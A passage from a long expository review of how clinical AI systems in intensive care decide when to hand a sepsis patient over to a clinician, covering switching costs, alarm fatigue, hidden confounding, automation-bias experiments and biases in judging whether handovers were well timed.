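Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues handle this with a decision process in two layers. The first layer decides who acts, based on the current state and on who acted last. In the second, that person or program chooses an action, which determines the next state. The total cost to minimise is

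$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} \big( h_t + u_t + k_t \big).$$

At each step $t$, $h_t$ is the harm from the action, $u_t$ is the penalty for using whoever acts, and $k_t$ is the penalty for a change of control since the previous step. Because the decision depends on who acted last, the system might leave one patient with the clinician who is already treating her and leave another patient in the same state with the algorithm.

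A six-hour example shows the effect. Suppose the algorithm is in control at the start. After a deduction for the clinician's time, the clinician scores 3 points higher than the algorithm in each of hours 1, 3 and 5, and 1 point lower in each of hours 2, 4 and 6.

| Plan | Gain before switching costs | Changes of control | Net gain at 2 points per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
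| Whoever is better each hour | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| Clinician throughout | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Without a penalty for switching, the best plan changes control every hour. With a penalty of 2 points per change, the best plan hands over once and leaves the clinician in charge, because giving the algorithm a single hour back gains 1 point but loses 4 for the two changes. A penalty that is too high prevents useful handovers. At 7 points per change, the algorithm would keep the patient for all six hours, even though the clinician would do better overall.

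In Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues' driving simulation, the program learned to let the machine drive in light traffic and to call the human driver as traffic increased. When the researchers set both penalties to zero, it called the human more often in heavy traffic. They assumed that people perform equally well immediately after a switch, which they acknowledge is often untrue. A doctor who has just arrived may need 15 minutes to understand the case, and a fixed penalty per switch only roughly accounts for that delay.

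A system could avoid repeated changes of control by handing over once, permanently. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) compares this with handing over individual steps, using news summaries and route-planning problems. It recommends a single handover when the expert can finish a task but can't do isolated steps of it. Doctors can make isolated decisions, but a treatment plan for shock usually runs over several hours, so their situation is closer to the one that calls for a single handover. The paper also notes that neighbouring handover points may differ very little, in which case a system gains little by considering every one.

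### Seventeen false handovers a day

If each patient has one false alarm every 28 hours, as with the CUSUM monitor in the 90-minute example, a 20-bed unit has

$$20 \times \frac{24}{28} \approx 17$$

false handovers a day. At 15 minutes each, they take more than four hours of a doctor's day. If two patients a day really do need a handover, only about one call in nine is genuine.

Seventeen signals would add little to the alarms ICU staff already hear. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) is a study of every monitor alarm in five adult ICUs in San Francisco over 31 days. It counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about 3,700 a day in a 20-bed unit. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast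 rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

More recent counts are lower but still high. In *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units*, a surgical and a medical ICU each had about 123 alarms per bed per day, while two units set up for COVID-19 patients had 142 and 157. Alarms were thus most frequent in the emergency units, when staff have the least time to spare. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites earlier studies in which 72% to 99% of monitor alarms were irrelevant or needed no action.

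A handover takes more of a clinician's time than most of these alarms, because the clinician can't dismiss it by glancing at a screen. Hospitals could therefore set a limit on handovers before choosing the threshold. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that developers agree an "alert budget" with the clinical team before training a model. In its example, a program scores each patient in a 20-bed ICU six times a day. If staff will accept at most two alerts a day, no more than 1.7% of the 120 daily scores can trigger one. If staff also want at least one alert in three to be useful, many otherwise accurate models would fail.

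Reducing false handovers makes the 90-minute deadline harder to meet. Raising the CUSUM threshold from 4 to 6 would cut false handovers in the 20-bed unit from 17 a day to just over two, but detection would take 62 minutes and the total time would reach 107 minutes. Even a threshold of 5, with about six false handovers a day, would miss the deadline by seven minutes. A unit that can't accept 17 false handovers a day would need a better signal, a faster takeover or a system that predicts the change.

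False handovers may also slow the takeover. If doctors respond more slowly after many false calls, the signal has to come earlier, which usually requires a more sensitive threshold and produces more false calls. Bonafide and colleagues' results are consistent with the first step, but the slowest responses in their study followed at least 80 needless alarms from one patient in two hours. These results don't justify assuming the same effect from 17 calls spread across a unit over a whole day.

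### When the doctor is already busy

With 17 false handovers a day at 15 minutes each, a doctor spends about 18% of the day on them. If calls arrive at random and one doctor answers them all, a patient who needs help has roughly an 18% chance of finding the doctor busy with a false handover. In those cases the average wait would be at least seven minutes, which is more than the three minutes to spare.

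The cost of a handover should therefore depend on how many patients are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a language model that can answer a question itself or send it to a queue of experts. The paper assigns a fee $c_{\text{exp}}$ to each deferral, a charge $c_{\text{hold}}$ to each step a question waits, and a cost $c_e$ to each wrong answer the model gives. The system defers when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of adding one more question to the queue.

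In a simple version, the experts finish one question per step with probability $\mu$. If $b$ questions are already waiting and we ignore later arrivals, one more deferral costs

$$c_{\text{exp}} + c_{\text{hold}}\left(\frac{b+1}{\mu} - 1\right).$$

The fraction is the average number of steps until the experts finish the new question, and the first step carries no penalty. The table uses $c_{\text{exp}} = 1$, $c_{\text{hold}} = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$ and $c_e = 20$.

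| Questions already waiting | Cost of one more deferral | Defer if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 6 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 40% |

Saketos and colleagues' full method also accounts for the delay that each deferral causes for later questions. It estimates the model's accuracy as it runs, but it can check an answer only if it deferred the question and an expert has finished the review. If its estimate were too high, it might stop deferring and never get the feedback needed to correct it. It therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate, so it defers more often early on.

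Tests of the method used mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Taking the queue into account gave no benefit when experts always finished before the next question arrived, but it helped a great deal when they were slower. The method assumes that experts are always right and that their answers reveal whether the language model was wrong. A doctor's treatment can't reveal whether a dosing algorithm was wrong.

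A more serious difference is that an ICU patient, unlike an exam question, gets worse while waiting, perhaps slowly at first and then very quickly. A constant penalty per step is therefore a poor fit. Ordering the queue by how long each patient has before the last safe handover point would partly fix this. A patient with 20 minutes left should go ahead of one with three hours, even if the other patient arrived first and is more likely to benefit.

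A queue also means the system must call the clinician earlier. If a patient's condition changes at 14:00 and two patients are ahead in the queue, each taking 15 minutes, the system must call by 14:15 instead of 14:45. That leaves 15 minutes, or about three readings, to detect the change. But the queue rule makes the system less likely to call, so on a busy night it may not call until a doctor is free, when it is too late to prevent the harm.

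## Does the clinician who takes over make better decisions?

Early handover helps the woman only if her doctor treats her better from 20:00 onwards than the algorithm would have. The best reason to expect this is that the doctor can examine her. But the doctor hasn't been choosing her doses that day, and may rely too much on the algorithm's last recommendation.

### What the doctor can find at the bedside

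A doctor who examines the woman may hear fluid in her lungs or see swollen neck veins, which would suggest that her heart is struggling. The algorithm doesn't have these findings. Doctors treating past patients noticed and acted on such signs too, often without recording them in a form a program could use. An unrecorded factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome is called a hidden confounder.

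Hidden confounders bias what an algorithm learns from records, but they also strengthen the case for handover. Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024) point out in *When to Act and When to Ask* that these factors influenced the doctors' decisions, so the doctors must have had access to them. Gutman and colleagues explain that adding patients doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by hidden confounders, but measuring them might.

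### How a hidden factor widens the range of effects

No test on the records can reveal how strong the hidden confounding is. Researchers instead assume a limit on its strength and work out which treatment effects are possible within that limit. Let $e(x)$ be the share of patients in recorded state $x$ who received a treatment, and $e(x,u)$ the share among those who also had the hidden factor $u$. The usual assumption is

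$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))} \;\le\; \Lambda.$$

The researcher chooses $\Lambda$. A value of 1 means no hidden confounding. If half the patients in a state received the treatment, $\Lambda = 2$ means that the hidden factor could have made a patient's chance of receiving it as low as one third or as high as two thirds.

Suppose that half the patients were treated, and that 20% of the treated patients died, compared with 30% of the untreated. The treatment seems to prevent 10 deaths per 100 patients, but doctors may have given it mainly to patients who looked stronger. To find the true effect, we would need to know how many of the untreated patients would have died with treatment. *B-Learner* (Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the possible range. With death rates this low, the range is $20\%/\Lambda$ to $20\% \times \Lambda$, or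 10% to 40% for $\Lambda = 2$. Similarly, between 15% and 60% of the treated patients would have died without treatment.

Averaging the known and unknown halves gives a death rate of 15% to 30% if everyone is treated and 22.5% to 45% if nobody is. The effect of treatment could therefore be anything from 30 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 7.5 more.

| $\Lambda$ | Possible chance of having been treated | Change in deaths per 100 | Decision |
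|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −10 | Treat |
| 1.2 | 45% to 55% | −14.7 to −5.5 | Treat |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | −20.8 to 0 | Borderline |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | −30 to +7.5 | Defer |

Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*, proposed deferring when the estimated range for a treatment's effect includes zero. They tested this on a dataset with one factor deliberately hidden, and the error rate fell as the program deferred more cases.

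In this example, the recommendation becomes uncertain when $\Lambda$ reaches the ratio of the two death rates, $30/20 = 1.5$. Oprescu and colleagues suggest finding this tipping point and asking whether confounding that strong is plausible, which it often could be in an ICU. In the earlier example, fluid helps in early septic shock and harms in late shock, and 70% of the recorded steps come from the early phase. If doctors gave fluid in 95% of early-phase steps and 5% of late-phase ones, they would give it in 68% of steps overall, which is odds of about 2.1. The odds in the late phase would be about 0.053, so $\Lambda$ would have to be about 40. The range would then be so wide that the system would defer every such decision, which would be right because the doctors can recognise the phase.

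### Comparing the algorithm with the doctors in the records

A rule that depends only on whether the range includes zero doesn't account for how well the doctors do. In the example with the 20% and 30% death rates, 25% of patients died under the doctors' decisions. If $\Lambda = 1.2$, treating everyone would be better, because at most 22% would die. If $\Lambda = 2$, up to 30% could die, so the doctors might be doing better.

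Ghoummaid and Shalit's method, CARED, includes the doctors' results in the choice. Let $Y^-(a)$ and $Y^+(a)$ be the lowest and highest plausible outcomes of treatment option $a$, where higher is better. For a past patient whose doctor chose option $m$ and whose outcome was $y$, the costs of choosing $a$ and of deferring are

$$C(a) = Y^+(1-a) - Y^-(a), \qquad C(\text{defer}) = Y^-(1-m) - y.$$

In the example, the outcome is survival per 100 patients. With $\Lambda = 2$, treating has a loss of $77.5 - 70 = 7.5$ and deferring has an average loss of −12.5, so the system defers. With $\Lambda = 1.2$, the loss is −5.5 for treating and −2.5 for deferring, so it recommends treatment.

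One weakness is that $y$ is a single patient's outcome, which depends partly on luck. In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead base the probability of deferring on how much the outcome ranges for the two options overlap.

In Ghoummaid and Shalit's tests on simulated patients, CARED beat the simulated expert at every level of hidden confounding they assumed. An earlier method by Gao and Yin, which gives more weight to past cases where its policy and the expert agree, beat the expert only when the assumed level was close to the true one. Ghoummaid and Shalit also tested CARED on data from real premature infants, with simulated outcomes. They programmed the expert to choose perfectly in 59% of cases, and CARED did best when it deferred about 60% of cases to the expert.

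Learning when to defer was easier in the second test than it would be in an ICU. The expert was perfect whenever the infant's mother had worked during pregnancy, and the records included that information. The woman's doctor, however, has an advantage that depends on findings nobody has recorded. Both tests covered single decisions, and deferring meant using the choice the simulated expert had already made. Ghoummaid and Shalit acknowledge that real experts may behave differently once a system is in use.

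### A doctor who arrives at 20:00

SLTD also assumes that the clinician who takes over will follow a fixed policy, which Joshi and colleagues usually estimate from past records. But many doctors in such records had been treating their patients for hours. A doctor who had given the woman fluid at 08:00 would have watched her pressure rise and then slip, and might have suspected her heart by 20:00. If an algorithm had chosen her doses for those twelve hours, a doctor called at 20:00 would find a pressure of 57 mmHg without having watched those changes. The FDA warns about this loss of situational awareness. Some doctors in the records had also just started a shift, but a colleague had usually briefed them.

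The doctor may also anchor on the algorithm's last recommendation and adjust it too little. If the recommendation was 600 mL, the doctor might cut it to 300 mL when the woman should have none.

A direct test would follow clinicians as they took over patients from an algorithm and treated them for several hours. The closest experiments gave clinicians advice, or withheld it, for one decision at a time.

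### Missed treatments after a deferral

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether clinicians decide as usual when a system defers to them (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*). They recruited 259 clinicians, nearly all in hospital medicine, and gave each nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The cause could be any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), each of which has its own treatment.

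Clinicians had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two groups. One group saw all of the AI's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to be harmful. The results below cover only the predictions chosen for withholding, about 89% of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
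|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed 11 more needed treatments per 100 than they had without AI. They had all ticked a box confirming that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it that way, or may have given too much weight to the diagnoses that remained on the screen. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 13 among the rest, but the study was not designed to test this difference.

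The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the rise in missed treatments, but not the difference between the two randomised groups. The finding matters most for partial handovers. If the woman's system stopped advising on fluid but still recommended a norepinephrine dose, her doctor might pay too little attention to the fluid decision.

### Doctors and an algorithm on complex sepsis cases

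*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to the woman's case, which ran from October to December 2025. It used a model that finds the 100 most similar steps in past records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In the records of 6,928 other patients, the model's policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy, but this advantage disappeared in complex cases where the plausible treatments differed widely.

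The researchers then wrote up six complex cases from real patients. They looked for cases similar to the woman's, such as patients with borderline blood pressure and a history of heart failure who had recently received a lot of fluid. Each of 228 US critical care physicians treated four to six of the cases, choosing from 14 to 16 plans for the next four hours. Each physician had one case without advice and the rest with one of three types of advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every plan beforehand, and the table shows how often physicians chose a plan with the top rating.

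| Type of advice | Best plan chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Without advice, physicians chose a best plan 47.1% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the model's recommendation. This supports handing over complex cases. The physicians may have done better because the written cases included examination findings and scans from the patients' discharge notes, which the model did not use. The physicians were new to each patient, like a doctor who takes over from an algorithm.

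This evidence is limited to six cases, and the researchers chose some of them because the model had rated several very different treatments as plausible, which makes its recommendations likely to look poor. The physicians had a tidy written summary and no emergency to deal with, but they still missed the best plan more than half the time, so handing over a complex case does not guarantee good treatment. The ratings are also expert opinion, and nobody knows whether the patients would have lived longer on the top-rated plans.

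The experiment gives mixed evidence on anchoring. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, versus 8.0% without advice, and the increase was about the same whether the advice was good or poor. But when the advice was poor, many chose a plan one step away from it, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor plan. These plans were much more likely to be among the best than those further away. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a surprising recommendation made some physicians reassess the patient. Physicians with a single recommendation did better overall than those without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

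### Do doctors stop unsafe doses?

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested doctors in more realistic conditions. Each of 38 ICU physicians saw six patients with sepsis in a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. For each patient, the physician chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor, then saw a recommendation presented as coming from an AI. The researchers had made up all six recommendations, and two were unsafe, with far too much or too little fluid, vasopressor or both.

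The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses if a machine were about to give them automatically, or 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion are counted. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe doses. When the nurse, following a script, argued for an unsafe dose, two junior doctors changed their minds and let it through.

The woman's doctor would have a harder task than the physicians in the simulation, who had already committed to their own dose, had no time pressure, and knew that nobody had tested the system on current patients. The simulation's unsafe doses were also extreme. The woman's 600 mL is unsafe only because her heart has changed, so a doctor who hasn't noticed the change has little reason to stop the dose.

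AI advice can influence doses even when doctors are free to ignore it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 ICU doctors written sepsis cases. Doctors who saw an AI suggestion prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 mL per hour from those prescribed for the same patient without advice. Over four hours, that is 360 mL, more than half of the woman's 600 mL. Showing doctors what others had prescribed had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. The study had no correct dose for comparison, so it can't show whether the AI's influence made treatment better or worse.

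### What the handover message should contain

These experiments tested pieces of a handover message, but none tested a complete one. For the woman at 20:00, a message might read:

> Mean arterial pressure was 56 at 08:00, 67 at 12:00 and 64 at 16:00. It is now 57; the forecast was 67. The patient received 750 mL of fluid between 08:00 and 16:00, and norepinephrine was increased at 16:00. Heart function has not been measured. A decision about fluid is needed now. The system is not advising for or against it.

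The case for including the trend and recent doses is based mainly on reasoning. On its own, a pressure of 57 looks much like the 56 at 08:00, when fluid was a good choice. The full sequence shows that her pressure rose after the first 600 mL and later fell despite more norepinephrine, which should make a doctor suspect a new problem. The doctors in these experiments already had a chart or a written summary, so the results don't show how much worse they would have done without one.

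There is little evidence that explaining the system's reasons would help. In the 2023 study, adding a list of the measurements that had most influenced the AI's suggestion made almost no difference to doses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) recorded where 19 of the physicians in the simulated ward were looking. They looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, but did not clearly look at the explanations more, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Festor and colleagues also found no sign that unsafe advice made physicians look back at the chart or monitor to work out what was wrong.

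Those explanations gave reasons for a dose, however, and an explanation of why the algorithm stopped could be more useful. If the message says "Heart function: not measured", the doctor can scan the patient's heart. The message should state what the system has observed and leave the diagnosis to the doctor, because a forecast error alone doesn't identify the cause and a wrong guess could also anchor the doctor's judgment. The last sentence of the message is meant to prevent missed treatments like those in Jabbour and colleagues' study. It may not be enough, since the clinicians in that study missed treatments even though they had confirmed that they understood what a deferral meant.

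It is harder to decide whether to show the clinician the system's last recommendation. The strongest evidence for hiding it comes from *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021). In that study, 198 members of the public judged whether wildlife photographs that an AI had deferred on contained an animal. People were right 58.4% of the time with no information about the AI and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred. Across all conditions, showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it, because people already tended to be right about the photographs the AI got right.

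A system that defers well keeps the cases it handles best, so its recommendations will be less accurate than usual on the cases it hands over. In the wildlife data, the AI was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept but only 57.7% of those it deferred. A doctor who had learned to trust such a system from its usual performance would trust it too much at a handover. But the task was very different from medicine, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other tasks or for experts.

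In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, by contrast, physicians did at least as well with a single recommendation as without one, even though the recommendation was usually not the best plan. This study deserves more weight than the wildlife experiment because it involved the right kind of doctors and decisions. But its physicians did not know that the system had classified itself as unfit to decide, and knowing this could change how they used its advice.

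The message has to include doses the woman has already received, because they affect what she needs next. For a dose not yet given, I would have the doctor enter a plan before seeing the algorithm's recommendation. The physicians in Festor and colleagues' simulation worked in this order and stopped most of the unsafe doses, but the study had no comparison group that saw the recommendation first.

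## Why do patient outcomes mislead about whether a handover was well timed?

Suppose the algorithm hands over at 20:00. The woman's doctor scans her heart, withholds the fluid and gives a diuretic, and by midnight her blood pressure is steady. A colleague who reads the chart the next morning may conclude that she was never in much danger and that the call wasted an hour of the doctor's time. If she had died, the same colleague might think the call came too late. The chart supports neither conclusion, because it doesn't show how she would have done if the algorithm had made the 20:00 decision itself.

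### The missing comparison

To judge the timing, we would need to know the same woman's outcome both with a doctor in charge from 20:00 and with one in charge from midnight, and we can observe only one of these. SLTD estimates the other with a model, but a hospital reviewing its own patients can only compare her with other people, who were ill in different ways.

Suppose a handover lowers the risk of death for drifting patients from 40% to 30% and never causes a death. Out of 100 such patients, 30 die despite the handover, 10 live because of it, and 60 would have lived without it. A reviewer can't tell from the 70 survivors' charts which 10 the handover saved.

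When handovers work better, more of them look unnecessary. If treatment after handover cut the risk of death from 40% to 5%, 95 of the 100 patients would survive and their handovers would all look like false alarms, although 35 of them had saved a life. A developer who counted every survivor as a false alarm and raised the threshold to prevent such handovers would also remove the ones that save lives.

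People can also credit a handover with an improvement it didn't cause. In *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions*, Redelmeier and Shafir (2024) surveyed 1,497 patients and 100 clinicians and found that both groups were more willing to continue a dubious treatment if symptoms had improved slightly after it, even though the improvement could have been a coincidence. This mistake is easy to make with handovers because handover signals tend to sound when readings are at their worst, and some of those readings will be better an hour later whether the algorithm or the clinician is choosing the doses.

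### A helpful system that looks harmful

Comparing groups of patients can also mislead. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 200 drift and 800 stay stable. Handover cuts the drifting patients' risk of death from 40% to 30%, as before, and leaves the stable patients' risk at 5%. The system distinguishes the two groups fairly well, handing over 150 of the drifting patients and 40 of the stable ones.

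| | Drifting patients (deaths) | Stable patients (deaths) | All patients (deaths) | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over | 150 (45) | 40 (2) | 190 (47) | 24.7% |
| Not handed over | 50 (20) | 760 (38) | 810 (58) | 7.2% |

Without the system, 120 patients would have died instead of 105, so it saved 15 lives. But the death rate among the patients it handed over is more than three times the rate among the rest, so a hospital that looked only at the last column might switch it off.

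Epidemiologists call this confounding by severity. The system hands over patients who are more likely to die, so a high death rate among them partly reflects good selection. A worse system can look better. Suppose another system hands over 19% of each group at random, whatever the patients' condition, which is again 190 patients. It would save about four lives, and it would appear to help because the death rate would be 10% among those patients and 12% among everyone else.

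Comparing drifting patients only with each other would give the right answer (30% of those handed over die, against 40% of the rest), but that requires a record of who was drifting. Using an imperfect severity score instead doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the score is high for 80% of drifting patients and 10% of stable ones, whether or not the system handed them over. Among patients with a high score, 29% of those handed over die, against 17% of the rest. Among patients with a low score, 16% of those handed over die, against 6% of the rest. Handover still looks harmful in both groups because the system has picked out drifting patients whom the score missed.

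A program that learns from such records can learn the same error. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes policies trained on the records of 19,275 ICU patients with sepsis. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records included almost no equally sick patients who went untreated, so there was little evidence that minimal treatment would be worse. A handover rule trained on the 1,000 patients above, without a record of drift, could similarly learn to leave the sickest patients with the algorithm.

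### Patients have to survive to be handed over late

Death rates after handover can also make late handover look safer than early handover, because they leave out patients who died before it. Suppose handover makes no difference, and 100 patients start to drift at 14:00 in each of two units. One unit hands over immediately, and 36 of its 100 patients die. The other waits until 22:00. By then 20 patients have died, so it hands over the remaining 80, of whom 16 (20%) die later.

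In both units, 36 patients die. But if researchers compare early handovers with late ones, the death rates are 36% and 20%, which makes waiting eight hours look much safer. The late group leaves out the 20 patients who died before they could be handed over at 22:00. This is called immortal time bias because patients had to survive the first eight hours to be counted in the late group.

Immortal time bias can be large in real data. Yates, Parks and Dodd (2025), in *Quantifying Potential Immortal Time Bias in Observational Studies in Acute Severe Infection*, describe a study of an antiviral drug in ICU patients with severe influenza. A simple comparison gave a hazard ratio of 0.52, meaning treated patients died at about half the rate of untreated ones. When the researchers counted each patient as untreated until the first dose, the ratio rose to 0.87, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to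 1.61. Yates and colleagues also simulated the study with a drug that did nothing, and the simple comparison gave a ratio of 0.25, so the bias could have produced the whole apparent benefit.

A study of permanent handover could make this mistake through its definitions. *Suspected bias in selection criteria of target subpopulation and its validation* criticises an analysis of a blood-filtering treatment for septic shock that counted patients as treated only if they had received two sessions, 24 hours apart. Nobody in the treated group died before day 3. If researchers counted a handover as permanent only if the clinician kept the case for at least 24 hours, they would likewise leave out every patient who died six hours after the clinician took over.

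Length of stay can mislead too, this time by making the system look worse than it is. *New-onset atrial fibrillation can be falsely associated with increased length of stay* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem for a heart rhythm disorder that can start at any time in the ICU, since patients who stay longer have more time to develop it. They also have more time to be handed over. If every patient had a 10% chance of a handover each day, regardless of condition, 19% of patients who stayed two days would have at least one, compared with 65% of those who stayed ten. Handover would then appear to prolong ICU stays.

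Measuring survival from the time of handover doesn't solve the problem. If a patient will die at 06:00 whatever anyone does, they live ten hours after a handover at 20:00 but only six after one at midnight, so the earlier handover seems to add four hours of life. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* lists this problem, called lead time bias, among the frequent errors in studies of health records. Lead time bias makes early handover look better, whereas the bias in the example of the two units made late handover look better, and a careless study could contain both.

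### Reviewers who know how it ended

A hospital could instead ask experienced doctors to read cases and judge whether the handover came at the right time. The doctors can consider details that a death rate leaves out, but they usually know whether the patient lived, and knowing this changes how they judge the same care.

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthesiologists were less likely to rate the same care as appropriate when the injury was permanent.

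Later experiments found the same outcome bias in other doctors. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10, where 5 or below meant insufficient. Only the last sentence of each case, which gave the patient's outcome, varied. The average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25, barely a pass, when the patient did badly.

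*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit* tested 191 doctors, mostly emergency physicians. They rated care lower after a bad outcome in three of four cases. The exception was a case the researchers wrote to show excellent care. One case can't establish a pattern, but it's plausible that outcomes affect ratings most when the right decision is debatable, as it nearly always is with the timing of a handover.

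Taking the outcome into account can be rational. Among the 810 patients who stayed with the algorithm in the earlier example, 20 of the 58 who died had been drifting (34%), compared with 30 of the 752 who survived (4%). A death is therefore evidence that the patient had drifted. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could have known this from the data available at 20:00, which is what a reviewer has to judge. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, made sure participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Participants still rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the decision had turned out well.

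Reviews also tend to start with a death, which makes reviewers more likely to judge that a handover came too late. A committee that examined the 58 deaths would find 20 drifting patients whom the system had kept, and might count 20 missed handovers. But handing over all 50 drifting patients whom the system had kept would have saved only five of the 20 who died. The committee would never see the 15 patients whom handover had saved, or the 38 stable survivors whose handovers took up doctors' time unnecessarily. If it lowered the threshold after every such review, false handovers would keep rising.

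### How few records match a policy

Off-policy evaluation seems to avoid these problems because it estimates how a policy would have done from the records of patients treated in other ways. One common family of methods, importance sampling, looks for patients whose recorded treatment happens to match what the policy would have chosen. It gives the patient with history $H$ the weight

$$w(H) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

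where $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation and $\pi_b$ is the clinicians' policy. If $\pi_e$ always picks a single treatment, one mismatch makes the weight zero and the patient drops out. Patients who match throughout get a large weight because they have to stand in for everyone who didn't.

Over a long stay, hardly anyone matches. Suppose the recorded care agrees with the policy with probability 0.7 at each of 18 four-hour steps. The share of patients who match throughout is

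$$0.7^{18} \approx 0.16\%,$$

or about 8 out of 5,000. Each of the 8 represents more than 600 others. If their true death rate is 20%, the standard error of the estimate is about 14 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point benefit of handover in the example.

Agreement of 70% is also optimistic for a policy that departs from usual practice. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) report in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that in 513 of the AI Clinician's 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended one. They offer this as evidence that the system avoids rare treatments, but in the other 237 states, 5% or less of the decisions matched.

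Gottesman and colleagues counted the matches in their own sepsis data and found that, on average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had any weight under the learned policy. These patients' records were unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps instead of 13, because a short stay gives the policy and the doctors fewer chances to disagree. Even a policy that always picked the doctors' most common treatment left only 167 patients with any weight. Short records don't fully solve the problem. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drug treatment after a stroke with only two decisions per patient, and the 44,894 patients provided about as much information as 94 patients who all matched.

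For a handover rule, the clinician's decisions after the handover match the records automatically, so only the algorithm's decisions reduce the number of usable patients. If the algorithm makes the first six decisions and a clinician makes the rest, $0.7^6 \approx 12\%$ of patients match, or about 590 of the 5,000. If the algorithm makes the first twelve, about 70 match. Estimates are therefore least reliable for late handovers, which makes it hard to measure the harm caused by waiting. They also leave out the takeover delay, because none of the doctors in the records had taken over from an algorithm.

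### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The patients whose treatment matches a policy can also be unrepresentative. Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors, and one standard estimator ranked it above the doctors, the learned policy and random treatment. The only patients who matched this policy were those who received neither treatment, and they were the least sick.

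In 2019, Jeter and colleagues raised this problem in a critique of the AI Clinician. In most of their runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians' policy. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the estimator had effectively considered only healthy patients, but argued that this did not explain their own result. The AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, so a bias towards untreated patients should not favour it. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had built a different model, from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments.

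The reply is persuasive about that bias, but it concedes that the method can give a top score to a policy that would kill people. A top score therefore isn't enough evidence for any policy. Komorowski and colleagues themselves call off-policy evaluation a very difficult problem and say the system was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

Another piece of evidence for the AI Clinician was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, found the same pattern for their own learned policy. They found a similar pattern when they replaced the policy's recommendations with random doses or with no treatment at all. Most recommended doses were small compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so a big gap between the recommended and actual dose usually meant that the patient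 had received a very large dose, and the sickest patients are the ones who receive such doses.

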